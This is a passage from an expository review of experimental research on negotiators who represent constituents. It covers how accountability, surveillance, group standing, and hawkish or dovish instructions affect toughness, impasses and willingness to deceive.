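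Nobody appears to have published a newer average for representation or accountability, and later work has addressed other questions. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis, confirmed that high time pressure makes negotiators concede more and agree more often. *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of research since the 1960s, adds trust, immoral behaviour, group status and divided constituencies to the list of influences on representatives.

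An average effect for one variable can also mislead when that effect depends on another variable. Mosterd and Rutte found that the effect of time pressure reversed for representatives, making them more competitive. No one would expect this from the averages of 0.37 for time pressure and 0.24 for representation.

### Several pressures at once

Most experiments vary only two or three conditions, but a real negotiator may face demanding constituents, a stubborn opponent and reporters all at once. *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* (Druckman, 1992) therefore varied many conditions together. In the study, 41 young scientists and 17 people from a diplomatic academy in Vienna played delegates to a conference on gases that deplete the ozone layer. Each read scenarios for four stages of the talks and answered questions about what they would do, without a live opponent. The main issue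 was how much power to give an international commission, on a scale from 1 to 7. Every delegate's country started at 1, a commission with no authority to enforce its standards.

One version of the scenarios combined conditions that should encourage compromise. In the first stage, for example, delegates read that they were only advisers, were not directly accountable to constituents or government agencies, and should spend their time studying the issues. In the opposite version, they read that they were the primary representative, had "sole responsibility" for an outcome acceptable to their constituents, and had to prepare a strategy. The two versions differed on sixteen variables. A third version, which only the scientists received, kept the conditions unfavourable to compromise for three stages and switched to the favourable ones at the end.

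| Share reaching agreement | Conditions for compromise | Conditions against compromise | Switch in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 61% | 19% | 43% |
| Diplomats | 75% | 13% | – |

The scientists who got the switch became more willing to compromise in the last stage, so early toughness did not lock them in.

Across both samples, the difference between the first two versions had an effect of 0.59 on yielding. The average effect across the meta-analysis's 70 comparisons, which covered all eight influences, was 0.31. Druckman concluded that experiments testing one variable at a time may underestimate the combined effect of these influences in real negotiations.

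As standardised differences, the two figures are 1.46 and 0.65, so changing the whole set of conditions had a little more than twice the effect of changing a typical one. Each stage changed at least five conditions, and five effects of average size would produce an r of about 0.85 if they added up. The combined effect is large but well below that. Some of the conditions may overlap, and at least one seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. The version that favoured compromise ended with a mediator suggesting a solution, and participants judged that this made them less flexible than anything else in that stage did.

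The simulation cannot show how much of the 0.59 is due to accountability, because accountability changed along with the delegate's role, the preparation and the other conditions. Druckman asked the participants to compare the conditions in pairs and say which made them more flexible. Being an adviser ranked high, and limited media coverage ranked highest in the later stages. Being the primary representative did not stand out as a reason for inflexibility. These rankings are weak evidence, because people often misjudge what influences them, and the participants were stating intentions instead of making concessions to a real opponent. The rankings also give no grounds for raising the estimate for representation alone, even if the combined effect is strong.

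## Why does answering to constituents make negotiators tougher?

Psychologists have proposed at least five reasons why representatives concede less than people who bargain for themselves. A union official who refuses to lower her demand for a 5 per cent raise, for example, may assume that the members want a fight, or she may want their approval. If they are in the room, she may be afraid of looking weak in front of them. She may be new to the union and need to prove her loyalty. Or she may have spent a week drafting the demand with the members and now believe in it.

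All five explanations could be true of her at once, and the employer would see the same stubbornness whichever one was causing it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one factor and keep the others constant. Some experiments come close, but many change two or three at a time.

### Guessing what constituents want

Constituents often don't say how hard they want their representative to bargain. Alan Benton and Daniel Druckman tested what representatives then assume. As Gelfand and Realo describe it, some people negotiated for themselves, while others answered to a group that could divide up whatever they won. The experimenters told some representatives to cooperate, told others to compete, and gave the rest no instructions. Those without instructions bargained much like those told to compete, setting similarly competitive goals and often rejecting the other side's offers.

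Every representative's group had the same power over their rewards, so the design isolates the effect of knowing what the group wants. Instructions do seem to matter, and the similarity would mean little if they didn't. Gelfand and Realo date the experiment to 1973, but the design fits the title of a 1974 paper by Benton and Druckman, *Constituent's bargaining orientation and intergroup negotiations*. Druckman reports that in the 1974 paper, negotiators with a competitive constituent yielded less than those with a cooperative one (r = 0.26).

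Gruder's 1971 experiment suggests that representatives misjudge what their constituents want. The representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than they themselves did. If an experimenter assigns the two roles by chance, both groups should start out equally keen to win, so representatives who consistently see a difference must be mistaken, unless being a constituent makes people more demanding. This misjudgement could leave a group of moderates with a hard bargainer whom none of them wanted. Gruder's finding is only about beliefs, but Benton and Druckman's result connects those beliefs to behaviour.

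The source of the assumption is less clear. *Group Member Prototypicality and Intergroup Negotiation* (Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which negotiators judged coercion to work better than conciliation against an outside group. Negotiators who believe this may expect their constituents to believe it too. The assumption may also be limited to the Western students who took part in most of the experiments.

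### Wanting approval

A representative who knows what constituents want still has to care what they think. The psychologist Philip Tetlock described accountability as a means of enforcing norms. People who expect to justify their conduct look for behaviour that their audience will accept and that they can easily defend. On this account, whether accountability makes people tough depends on whether they believe a good representative is supposed to be tough.

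Gelfand and Realo predicted from this that accountability would make negotiators more competitive if they grew up with norms that favour individual achievement, and more cooperative if those norms favour harmony within the group. Their results supported the prediction, which would be hard to explain if accountability simply made people defensive.

The wish for approval is difficult to isolate because pleasing constituents and helping them usually require the same behaviour. A lawyer who fights hard for a client may want the client's praise or may just want the client to win. Adelberg and Batson (1978) studied a case in which pleasing constituents and helping them required different choices. Representatives had to choose a rule for allocating resources too scarce to meet everyone's needs. Accountable representatives were more likely to choose a rule they thought would please their constituents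 than the one that would help them most. This is good evidence that accountability makes people seek approval even at their constituents' expense. But the task was to share out help, so it provides little evidence about how hard such people would bargain.

The group's approval should also matter more to representatives who like the group and want to belong to it. According to Van Kleef and colleagues, Klimoski (1972) and Breaugh and Klimoski (1977) found that accountable representatives took longer to reach agreement, but only if they were attracted to their group.

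Assumed preference and the wish for approval are therefore better seen as two parts of one explanation than as rivals. Negotiators have a belief about what constituents want, and the wish for approval gives them a reason to act on it. Benton and Druckman's experiment changed the belief while keeping the group's power constant. The experiments on attraction to the group come closer to changing the motive. Either would have little effect without the other. For example, a union official who is sure that her members want a strike, but doesn't care what they think of her, has no reason to bargain harder.

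### Judged afterwards or watched throughout

Representatives have different things to worry about when they are watched throughout a negotiation than when they are judged on the result. Suppose the farm from the earlier example offers early delivery before the restaurant has offered quick payment in return. A partner who hears only about the finished deal learns that the farm earned 80 points, but a partner who is watching sees the farm give up 20 points with nothing yet in return. Surveillance could therefore discourage a representative from making the opening move in a good trade, even if the constituents would be happy with the result.

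Psychologists call this motive saving face, which means trying not to look foolish or weak in front of others. *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975) illustrates it with George Orwell's account of shooting an elephant in Burma. Orwell did not want to kill the animal, but about 2,000 people were watching and he was afraid of looking like a fool.

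They also describe a series of experiments by Brown (1970) that measured how much money people would give up to avoid embarrassment. Participants could earn a large sum by describing their feelings to a panel and demonstrating how they had performed an embarrassing task, or a smaller sum by writing an anonymous description. They gave up more money to avoid the panel when its members were going to evaluate them. Since there was a panel in both cases, the difference came from the prospect of evaluation rather than from simply having an audience.

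Brown's participants were not negotiating, and the panel was not a constituency. His results show that people care about saving face and will pay to do so, but not whether this makes representatives tougher. Druckman and Rozelle's own experiment provides much more direct evidence on that question.

Experimenters recruited 196 students at the University of Houston for a debate on either the virgin birth or natural methods of birth control. Each student first marked their own position on a scale from 1 to 8. The experimenters then assigned every student the extreme position on the opposite side and explained that defending it well would help win the contest. Students who felt unable to defend it could choose another position, including their own, but this might weaken their chances.

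Half the students expected to debate in private, report the outcome and be judged only on it. The others expected observers to watch the debate, rate their performance as well as the outcome, and give them feedback. Within each half, some students represented a team that would judge them, while others represented only themselves and answered to the experimenter.

| What students chose to defend | Judged on the outcome only | Also watched and judged on performance |
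|---|---|---|
| The assigned position | 44% | 55% |
| Their own position | 43% | 27% |
| Something in between | 13% | 18% |

Students who expected observers moved an average of 63 per cent of the way from their own position to the assigned one, compared with 49 per cent for the others. Moving further was the competitive choice in the contest, even though it meant giving up their own beliefs, because a student who went back to his honest view gave the other side an advantage.

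Druckman and Rozelle found no significant difference between students who represented a team and students who represented themselves. Being watched also had about the same effect whether the observers were teammates or the experimenter. Druckman and Rozelle suggested that the loyalty other researchers saw in representatives might come mainly from expecting constituents to evaluate their performance. People who represent only themselves might be just as stubborn if they expected the same evaluation.

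The design also rules out attachment to a prepared position, because the students had only just received a position they disagreed with and made their choice before planning any strategy. So expecting to be watched and judged can make people more competitive even without a prior commitment to the position they are defending.

The experiment ended before anybody debated, so it measured what students were willing to defend, not what they would have conceded to a live opponent. Also, the observers were to both watch the students debate and judge them, so we can't tell how much being watched would matter without the judgement. Brown's result suggests it would matter less.

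The effect was also small. Druckman puts it at an r of 0.18, the weakest of the five experiments behind his average of 0.28 for visibility. But every student was accountable for the outcome, so the experiment measured only what visibility added to that, not the full difference between accountable negotiators and negotiators who answer to nobody.

Students who expected observers described the debate more as a win-lose contest and less as a way of solving a problem. The shift was large among students who represented themselves and small among representatives, who leaned towards the win-lose view even when the debate was private. Representing a team may put people in a competitive frame of mind even without observers. But the students' view of the debate hardly predicted which position they chose (r = −0.16), so it probably doesn't explain the observers' effect.

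### Surveillance by constituents

Two other experiments in Druckman's analysis, one by Organ and one by Pruitt, Carnevale and colleagues (1986), compared negotiators whose constituents watched them with negotiators who were not watched. In both, negotiators yielded less when they were watched, with an r of 0.27 and about 0.28.

*Looking and competing*, a 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer on integrative bargaining, is harder to use as evidence. According to Gelfand and Realo, high accountability led negotiators to make more threats, commit themselves to fixed positions and try to dominate the other side, and it lowered their outcomes. The experiment also varied "visual access", meaning whether the two negotiators could see each other. Druckman instead lists this as whether teammates could see the negotiation, and Putnam and colleagues base their claim that surveillance matters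 even without accountability on this experiment. The experiment supports an effect of accountability, but it can't show that surveillance by constituents has a separate effect.

In other experiments, negotiators represented people who were watching them. In *Effects of representational role obligations on the process of children's distribution*, Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister also found that boys who represented a teammate rejected more offers and claimed more of the chips they were dividing. Their teammates were in the room, so the boys may have held out because they were loyal to them or just because they were embarrassed to give in.

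Surveillance by constituents doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Putnam and colleagues report that men used contentious tactics when constituents watched, but that women were more contentious than men when nobody did. They credit this finding to a paper by Carnevale and Lawler on time pressure, but it apparently comes from *Gender effects in negotiation*, a 1986 experiment by Pruitt and colleagues. The result fits better with Tetlock's idea that people do what they think their audience expects of them than with a simple fear of looking weak, which should make both men and women tougher. Women may expect an audience to disapprove of a woman who bargains aggressively.

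Accountability for conduct can also have a different effect when people are accountable for the result as well. Putnam and colleagues describe a job interview experiment by Tunguz and Carnevale (2011), in which people accountable for how they conducted the interview showed more positive emotion, while those accountable for both their conduct and the result suppressed it. The experiment didn't test bargaining, but it is a reason not to assume that the effects of the two kinds of accountability simply add up.

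### Proving one's loyalty

Representatives have more to prove when their constituents distrust them. Frey and Adams (1972) and Wall (1975) studied whether constituents' trust affects how their representative bargains. Summarising these and two similar experiments, Van Kleef and colleagues report that negotiators who feel distrusted by their constituents make tougher demands and reach fewer agreements.

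Outside the laboratory, organisations tend to watch negotiators they distrust. If being watched also makes negotiators tougher, it is hard to tell whether their toughness comes from the distrust or the surveillance.

Van Kleef and colleagues tested the related insecurity of being an atypical group member. In their first experiment, 114 students at the University of Queensland took a fake personality test that supposedly sorted them into "O-types" and "P-types". The experimenters told everyone that they were P-types. Some read that they were a near-perfect example of the type, while others read that a different answer to one or two questions would have made them O-types.

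Every student then represented the P-types in a negotiation over how many points each group would earn for three advertising posters. The group with more points would win a free lunch. Half the students read that their group would watch on screen and that they could explain themselves afterwards. The others read that their group would be busy filling in questionnaires. The opponent was a computer program that made the same series of small concessions to everyone. In each of six rounds, the students made an offer and could send a cooperative or a competitive message from a list.

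When their group was watching, marginal members sent more competitive messages and fewer cooperative ones than typical members did. When it wasn't, the two kinds of member did not differ significantly. This is what one would expect if marginal members were trying to impress their group. Noel and colleagues (1995) had found something similar outside negotiation, where marginal members recommended harsher treatment of outsiders than typical members did, but only in public.

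However, the marginal members did not demand more points. Average demands in all four conditions were between 524 and 557 points out of a possible 760. Accountability made no significant difference to demands either, which counts against the general claim that accountable representatives bargain harder. But the comparison may have been too weak to show a difference. When the experimenters asked the supposedly unwatched students whether the group had been watching, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely), so many of them were unsure.

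Van Kleef and colleagues suggested that tough talk is a low-risk way to look loyal, whereas a high demand risks an impasse that leaves the group with nothing. Marginal members might take that risk only for a group they really wanted to belong to. In a second experiment, all 110 students expected to be watched. The experimenters gave every group a creativity score of 92.5 but said the university's average was either 46.6 or 138.4, so that the group looked either gifted or dull.

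Marginal members again sent more competitive messages, 1.9 on average against 1.1 for typical members. This time they also demanded more points than typical members, but only if they represented a gifted group. This result is only just significant (p = 0.05).

Representatives of gifted groups, whether marginal or typical, demanded 545 points on average, compared with 496 for the others. This might be further evidence that people bargain harder when they value their group's approval. But the students were bargaining over points for advertising posters, and a group that has just been told it is creative may think its posters deserve more. Although the experimenters checked that the feedback had not changed the students' mood or self-esteem, that doesn't rule out this explanation.

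Both experiments show that standing in the group can affect how representatives behave, even when it is assigned at random. They are weaker evidence about why. Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether marginal members were trying to win acceptance. In the first experiment, surveillance also came with a chance to explain oneself afterwards, so we can't tell which of the two made marginal members talk tough. The computer opponent also ignored the messages. A human might have answered threats with threats, so tough talk could be riskier in a real negotiation.

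Insecurity may also produce loyalty only when people have some hope of acceptance. Van Kleef and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Jetten and colleagues in which marginal members who did not identify strongly with their group were less loyal if they expected it to reject them. A sales agent who is sure that head office will dismiss him has little reason to try to impress it.

National leaders may face a similar pressure. Rabbie and Bekkers (1978) argued that leaders with an unstable position tend to choose conflict with other groups. One possible reason is that they want to prove themselves and be re-elected. Another is that conflict unites the group and distracts it from the leader's troubles. This second reason would make a leader tougher even without any wish to show loyalty.

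### Believing in a prepared position

Representatives may also refuse to concede because they helped write the position they are defending. Unlike the other four explanations, this one does not depend on an audience. The union official who drafted the 5 per cent demand might stick to it even if the members would never find out what she had accepted.

The results behind Druckman's large average effect for preparation vary a lot. His own 1968 study found an effect of 0.48 in each of two comparisons, but an experiment by Bass (1966) found only 0.17. Bass suspected that some of the people assigned only to study the issues had been working out strategies, which would have made the two conditions more alike. His negotiators also had no deadline and nine issues to settle, compared with four in Druckman's study.

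Two experiments by Rappoport suggest that starting further apart makes people yield less mainly when they are committed to their positions. The effect of starting further apart was 0.74 when participants brought their own attitudes on social issues to the laboratory, but only 0.15 when the experimenter had trained them to hold different views. Druckman attributes the difference to commitment. That is plausible, but the comparison is between separate experiments, and nobody in either had to answer to constituents.

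The effect of preparation is also hard to separate from the effect of wanting approval, because groups planning a strategy tend to become more cohesive than groups studying the issues. In Klimoski's experiment, the two kinds of group took about equally long to reach agreement, and Druckman thinks this may be because they had become equally cohesive. If he is right, some of the effect of preparation comes from negotiators bonding with the people who will hear about the result. It is uncertain how much comes from belief in the position.

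### What happens if constituents speak up?

The five explanations make different predictions for cases where constituents clearly ask for cooperation, and for cases where they cannot watch the talks and judge only the result. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause of toughness.

| Reason for toughness | Constituents clearly ask for cooperation | Constituents see and judge only the result |
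|---|---|---|
| Assumed preference | Toughness disappears | Little change, since the assumption remains |
| Wish for approval | Accountability makes representatives more cooperative | They still pursue whatever result they think will please |
| Saving face | Conceding is less embarrassing in front of constituents, but may still be in front of others | Toughness falls |
| Insecure standing | Insecure representatives cooperate the most | They have less reason to talk tough, but still want an impressive result |
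| Prepared position | Little change if the request comes after preparation | Little change |

Asking a representative to be tough should change his bargaining less than asking him to cooperate, because representatives who hear nothing already assume that their constituents want them to compete. If constituents are more moderate than their representative thinks, telling him so might soften his bargaining.

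Insecure representatives are the hardest to predict. If they want acceptance, they should be the most eager to follow their group's request to cooperate. But if they feel distrusted, they may wonder whether the request is sincere, or whether the group will later blame them for being soft, so they might stay tough to be safe.

In Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment, accountable negotiators with a cooperative outlook yielded more than others. This fits well with the explanation that negotiators want their constituents' approval. Attachment to a prepared position can't easily explain the result, because it should make people less flexible whatever their outlook. A more direct test would vary when constituents ask for cooperation. If representatives soften when asked before they have drafted a position, but not when asked afterwards, then commitment to the draft is probably what holds them back.

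## How do hawkish, dovish and divided constituencies change the bargaining?

Representatives bargain harder for *hawkish* constituencies, which urge them to compete, than for *dovish* ones, which urge them to cooperate. When constituents disagree, the hawks usually have disproportionate influence. Whether bargaining harder helps the constituents depends on the other side. Two dovish sides do better than two hawkish ones, but when a dovish side faces a hawkish one, the dovish side tends to do worse.

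### Clear instructions

Constituents' instructions can have a very large effect on how much a negotiator yields. The effect in Organ's 1971 experiment was 0.66, which means that a negotiator urged to compete would yield less than one urged to cooperate about 89 times in 100.

Organ's constituents ranked above the negotiator in a simulated organisation, and they linked the attitude they wanted to a bargaining strategy. Druckman thinks this helps explain why Organ found a much larger effect than the 0.21 in Druckman's own 1967 experiment, which selected people by their existing attitudes. An order from a superior probably changes behaviour more than a general outlook does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

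Benton and Druckman (1974) found a more modest effect of 0.26, or about 65 times in 100. Representing a constituent made their 80 pairs of students more competitive, but less so if at least one negotiator's constituent asked for cooperation. One dovish constituency may therefore be enough to calm a negotiation. Dovish constituents would also want to know whether they get a worse deal as a result.

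### A few hawks are enough

Constituents often disagree about how hard to bargain. *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments in which people acted as sellers for a group that could contain both hawks and doves. The sellers had no live opponent, so another person's reactions could not explain their behaviour. A minority of hawks was enough to make the sellers competitive. They became more conciliatory only when every constituent favoured cooperation.

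Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give hawkish messages more weight than dovish ones, and the review *Negotiating as a Group Representative* also highlights hawks' greater influence. But the pattern could also arise because representatives already assume that constituents want toughness. A single hawk would confirm this assumption, and only a unanimous request for cooperation would clearly refute it. If hawks really carry extra weight, a representative who hears from a few of them should bargain harder than one who hears nothing.

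The hawks' influence did not depend on whether the deal needed majority or unanimous approval from the constituents. Suppose that two members of a five-person union committee want a fight and three want a quick settlement. The union's negotiator needs only the three doves if a majority can approve the deal, but either hawk can block it if approval has to be unanimous. A representative who was counting votes would therefore pay more attention to a hawkish minority under the unanimity rule, but the representatives studied did not.

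So fear of a veto is probably not the main reason for the hawks' influence. The sellers may have thought that a high price would please everybody, while a low one would please only the doves. By that reasoning, toughness is safer under either rule, at least until it causes an impasse.

The representatives' own values made no difference either. *Pro-social* people, who value good outcomes for others as well as themselves, responded to the factions in the same way as *pro-self* people, who care mainly about their own outcomes. This may be because pro-social sellers care about their constituents as well as the buyer. In *Interest (mis)alignments in representative negotiations*, Aaldering, Greer and colleagues (2013) found that pro-social representatives were more willing to sacrifice their own interests when only their constituents would benefit than when the other side would benefit as well.

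The status of a minority within the constituency does seem to matter. In *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, Aaldering and De Dreu (2012) gave representatives a constituency with a hawkish or a dovish majority and a minority of high or low status. The representatives then negotiated over several issues with room for trades. Those with a dovish majority found better trades than those with a hawkish majority, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. When the hawkish minority had high status, their agreements were as poor as those for a hawkish majority.

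The low-status hawks are a partial exception to the rule that any hawkish minority makes representatives competitive. Both results may still be right, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. The farm in the earlier example could take a hard line on payment to satisfy a few hawks and still trade away early delivery. So a few hawks might raise a representative's demands without making the agreement worse.

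### When both sides want the same thing

Hawkish constituencies can make their own representatives worse off. Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018), in *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes*, compared hawkish and dovish constituencies in integrative bargaining where both sides had the same kind of constituency. Representatives of hawks demanded more but earned less, both individually and jointly, than representatives of doves, who exchanged more information, used fewer contentious tactics and reached fewer impasses.

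Exchanging information helps because a trade depends on knowing what the other side values. If the restaurant never reveals that it cares much more about early delivery than about payment timing, the farm has no reason to offer early delivery in exchange for quick payment.

*Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022) reports four further experiments. In the first, 186 people, mostly students, negotiated an employment contract in pairs, one for a union and one for management. They bargained by online chat over five issues, including salary and health insurance. Each pair negotiated twice, once with points that made the bargaining purely distributive and once with points that allowed trades.

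Before each negotiation, the representatives saw three messages that supposedly came from their constituents. Both representatives in a pair received the same kind of message, either hawkish or dovish. Each could win a €30 bonus if the constituents approved the agreement.

| Pairs that reached an impasse | Both hawkish | Both dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive task | 17 of 46 (37%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |
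| Integrative task | 13 of 46 (28%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |

The numbers of pairs can be calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The difference is statistically significant in the integrative task (p = 0.014) but not in the distributive task (p = 0.096).

In the integrative task, each member of a pair earned 810 points if the pair made every useful trade and 645 if it met halfway on everything. Representatives of doves averaged 673 points and representatives of hawks 634, a significant difference. These averages count each impasse as 495 points per person, half the lowest joint outcome that any pair agreed on.

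Excluding impasses, both groups averaged about 689 points, according to a new calculation from the published figures. This suggests that the doves' whole advantage came from reaching agreement more often. In both groups, agreements captured only about a quarter of the points to be gained by trading fully instead of meeting halfway. The experiment therefore supports the claim that doves avoid impasses, but not that they find more creative deals.

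### When doves meet hawks

The second experiment used the same tasks with 220 people, but paired each representative of doves with a representative of hawks. Nobody told the representatives that the other side's constituents wanted something different.

Representatives of hawkish constituencies scored higher on average than representatives of dovish ones in both tasks, by 651 points to 507 in the distributive task and 764 to 576 in the integrative task. The difference in the integrative task narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), but it was significant when the 14 impasses were excluded (p = 0.022).

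*Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* predicts that doves will do well against each other, because accountable representatives have to justify the deal and so should resist giving too much away, even if their constituents want a friendly negotiation. It concludes that dovish preferences don't invite exploitation unless the other side is hawkish. That is a large exception, since constituents often can't choose whom they face.

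Most of the hawks' gain came at the doves' expense. In the integrative task, the joint outcome averaged about 1,341 points when a hawk faced a dove, almost the same as the 1,346 for two doves and more than the 1,268 for two hawks. So a hawk who meets a dove takes more of the value but, on average, does not seem to reduce the total.

### The constituents' dilemma

Together, the two experiments show what a constituency risks when it chooses instructions for its representative. The table gives the average points per representative in the integrative task. The last column shows the averages recalculated as if an impasse were worth nothing, which would be more realistic for a seller whose goods are about to spoil, for example.

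| Own constituency and the other side's | Impasse counts as 495 points | Impasse counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish, facing doves | 673 | 631 |
| Dovish, facing hawks | 576 | 513 |
| Hawkish, facing doves | 764 | 701 |
| Hawkish, facing hawks | 634 | 494 |

When an impasse is worth 495 points, a side earns more by being hawkish whatever the other side does. Against doves it earns 764 points rather than the 673 it would earn by being dovish, and against hawks it earns 634 rather than 576. But if both sides are hawkish for this reason, each gets 634 when both could have had 673 by being dovish. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

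If an impasse is worth nothing, hawkish instructions still earn more than dovish ones against doves, but against hawks they earn 494 points, slightly less than the 513 a dove would earn. The situation then resembles the game of chicken in Mosterd and Rutte's experiment. The 19-point difference is too small to rely on, and comparing separate experiments is risky anyway. Still, how bad an impasse is affects how attractive hawkish instructions are, and constituents who would suffer badly without a deal should be wary of giving them.

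A constituency could ask its representative to cooperate only as long as the other side does. This might keep most of the benefit of negotiating with other doves while limiting losses to hawks, but these experiments did not test it, because they compared only hawkish and dovish messages. The representative would also have to recognise a hawk before giving away information or concessions.

Publicly announced instructions may also influence the other side's negotiator. In *Intergroup Bargaining*, an experiment in which the experimenter played everyone except the participant, the opposing constituent's announced stance affected how the participant bargained, and the effect depended on how the opposing representative behaved. A union that announces a hard line may therefore change how management's negotiator bargains.

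Groups may not choose their instructions this deliberately. In *Ethnocentrism, Group Cohesion, and Constituent Pressure on Negotiators in Intergroup Conflict*, 32 groups of four male students negotiated through representatives over a conflict of both values and money. Constituents' pressure on their negotiators was related to the group's cohesion and to its ethnocentrism, its tendency to favour itself over outsiders. In the experiments with prewritten messages, by contrast, hawkishness is independent of everything else about the group.

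### Instructions compared with accountability

The other two experiments in *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* used an online scenario with no live opponent. Participants imagined they were lawyers in a patent dispute, negotiating a licence fee between $500,000 and $2.5 million. An email reminded them what their clients wanted. The other side opened with $750,000, and participants made a counteroffer and stated the lowest fee they would accept.

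The third experiment had 284 participants. (The abstract gives 248, but this seems to be a misprint, because the test statistics fit 284.) Lawyers with hawkish clients asked for about $350,000 more than lawyers with dovish clients, and their lowest acceptable fee was about $280,000 higher.

The email also told some of the lawyers that a successful resolution could lead to future business with the other company. This lowered their counteroffers by about $190,000 on average. The reduction was larger for lawyers with hawkish clients, but that difference might be due to chance (p = 0.069). In the two live experiments, expecting to negotiate with the same person again had made no difference. Perhaps people see a second round of bargaining as another chance to win, while the prospect of future business gives them a reason to stay on good terms.

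The fourth experiment, with 319 participants, varied accountability as well as the clients' wishes. Some lawyers read that pleasing the clients would help their firm's reputation and that the clients would fill in a satisfaction survey. Others read that pleasing the clients was not so important and would not affect their pay or reputation, and that there would be no survey. The rest read nothing about accountability.

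| Accountability | Perceived accountability (1 to 7) | Lowest acceptable fee (steps of $250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised | 5.50 | 4.19 |
| Not mentioned | 5.19 | 4.31 |
| Explicitly removed | 3.84 | 3.85 |

Lawyers who read nothing about accountability felt almost as accountable as those who read about the survey, and their lowest acceptable fee was about as high. Explicitly removing accountability lowered that minimum by roughly $115,000 compared with saying nothing (p = 0.020), for hawkish and dovish clients alike. This supports the idea that representing someone is enough to make people feel accountable. An experiment that adds a reminder to an already accountable role may therefore find little effect.

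The evidence is thin, though. The difference across all three conditions just misses significance (p = 0.052), and accountability did not significantly change the counteroffers. The lawyers in the low-accountability condition also read that pleasing their clients was "not so important", so they may have relaxed because they cared less about the clients' interests rather than because nobody would judge them.

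At least in this scenario, what clients wanted mattered more than whether they would evaluate the lawyer afterwards. Hawkish clients raised the counteroffer by about $310,000 and the lowest acceptable fee by $150,000.

### Permission to deceive

Constituents can also influence whether their representative lies. Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel (2020), in *Constituency Norms Facilitate Unethical Negotiation Behavior Through Moral Disengagement*, asked people how willing they were to use tactics such as making false promises and misrepresenting information, and treated these tactics separately from ordinary hard bargaining, such as opening with an extreme demand.

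Their first experiment suggests that simply representing a group makes people more willing to deceive. The 173 participants imagined that a rival had the same idea for an advertising campaign and that they had to persuade the rival to change it. Those who represented a team scored 3.54 on a seven-point scale of willingness to use unethical tactics, compared with 3.03 for those who negotiated for themselves.

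In the next experiment, most of the 171 students received messages from four supposed constituents, each of whom either tolerated deception or insisted on honesty. A control group learned nothing about their constituents' attitude to deception. Average willingness to deceive rose from 2.50 when no constituent tolerated deception to 2.86 when one did, 4.38 when three did and 4.50 when all four did. The increase was roughly linear, so a minority had no outsized influence, unlike the hawks in Steinel and colleagues' experiments.

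Aaldering and colleagues had thought a minority might matter less for deception because deception breaks a widely shared norm, whereas competing is normal in a negotiation. The students in the control group scored 3.67, in the middle of the range, so they could move in either direction. Representatives who already expect to compete have less room to become tougher. This fits the explanation that hawkish minorities are powerful because they confirm a default assumption.

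These were only stated intentions, so a third experiment measured behaviour. In it, 109 students negotiated with a programmed opponent over car advertisements, choosing their messages from a prewritten list. Students with permissive constituents sent an average of 3.87 unethical messages, compared with 2.79 when constituents did not mention ethics and 1.76 when constituents were strict. Only the difference between permissive and strict constituents was significant.

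Some of these messages are not obviously dishonest. One listed false promise was "I will really stick to our terms of agreement", which a student might have meant sincerely. Aaldering and colleagues reply that the students chose from labelled categories and so knew they were making a false promise, but the count is probably still only a rough measure of lying.

The last two experiments, with 167 and 322 people, tested whether hawkish messages have a similar effect even if they don't mention honesty.

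| Constituents' messages | Willingness, smaller experiment | Willingness, larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly tolerate deception | 4.27 | 3.79 |
| All urge competition | 4.03 | 3.78 |
| Mostly insist on honesty | 3.31 | 3.15 |

People whose constituents asked for toughness were about as willing to deceive as people whose constituents tolerated deception. Aaldering and colleagues see this as a slippery slope from hard bargaining to lying. They also found that people with permissive or competitive constituents showed more *moral disengagement*, a readiness to excuse themselves from ordinary moral rules. This statistically accounted for part of the constituents' effect on willingness to deceive.

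But neither experiment included representatives whose constituents said nothing, so the gap may exist mainly because strict messages made people more honest. The representatives in the first experiment faced the same scenario without any messages and scored 3.54, which is between the 3.78 and 3.15 of the larger experiment and somewhat closer to the competitive group. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it suggests that constituents who want an honest negotiator should ask for honesty explicitly.

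### What constituents reward

Representatives adapt to their constituents partly because they expect constituents to judge them. *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation*, a thesis with three studies, found that constituents gave higher ratings to representatives whose offers matched the constituents' own expectations, and were more likely to rehire them, whatever the outcome of the negotiation.

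The first study was based on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the second study, constituents disliked offers that differed from what they expected, whether the offers were more generous or less. In the third, constituents did not learn to overcome this bias over time.

The thesis attributes this to naive realism, people's tendency to think that they see a situation objectively and that anyone who sees it differently is mistaken. A constituent who believes that 60 per cent is the right demand may think a representative who asks for 50 or 70 has poor judgement, even if the deal turns out well.

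If this is right, toughness is riskier than representatives of divided groups may think, because doves would mark down a negotiator who asks for too much, just as hawks would mark down one who asks for too little. Representatives could also be penalized for finding an unexpected trade. The farm's negotiator might bring home 80 points instead of 50 by offering early delivery, and still lose the job because the partners had expected a firm line on both issues.

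## When does accountability fail to produce toughness?

Accountability can make representatives more cooperative if they expect to work with the other side again, or if they believe cooperating is the proper way to behave. Having to justify how they negotiated, rather than what they won, also seems to help people find better agreements.

These exceptions have two possible explanations. Accountability may make representatives competitive, with another factor occasionally outweighing that effect. Or, following Tetlock's idea that accountability enforces norms, it may strengthen whatever conduct the representative thinks is expected, which in most experiments is toughness. Both explanations predict tough bargaining when an American student represents a team in a single negotiation with a stranger, so only less typical cases can distinguish between them.

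### Expecting to work together again

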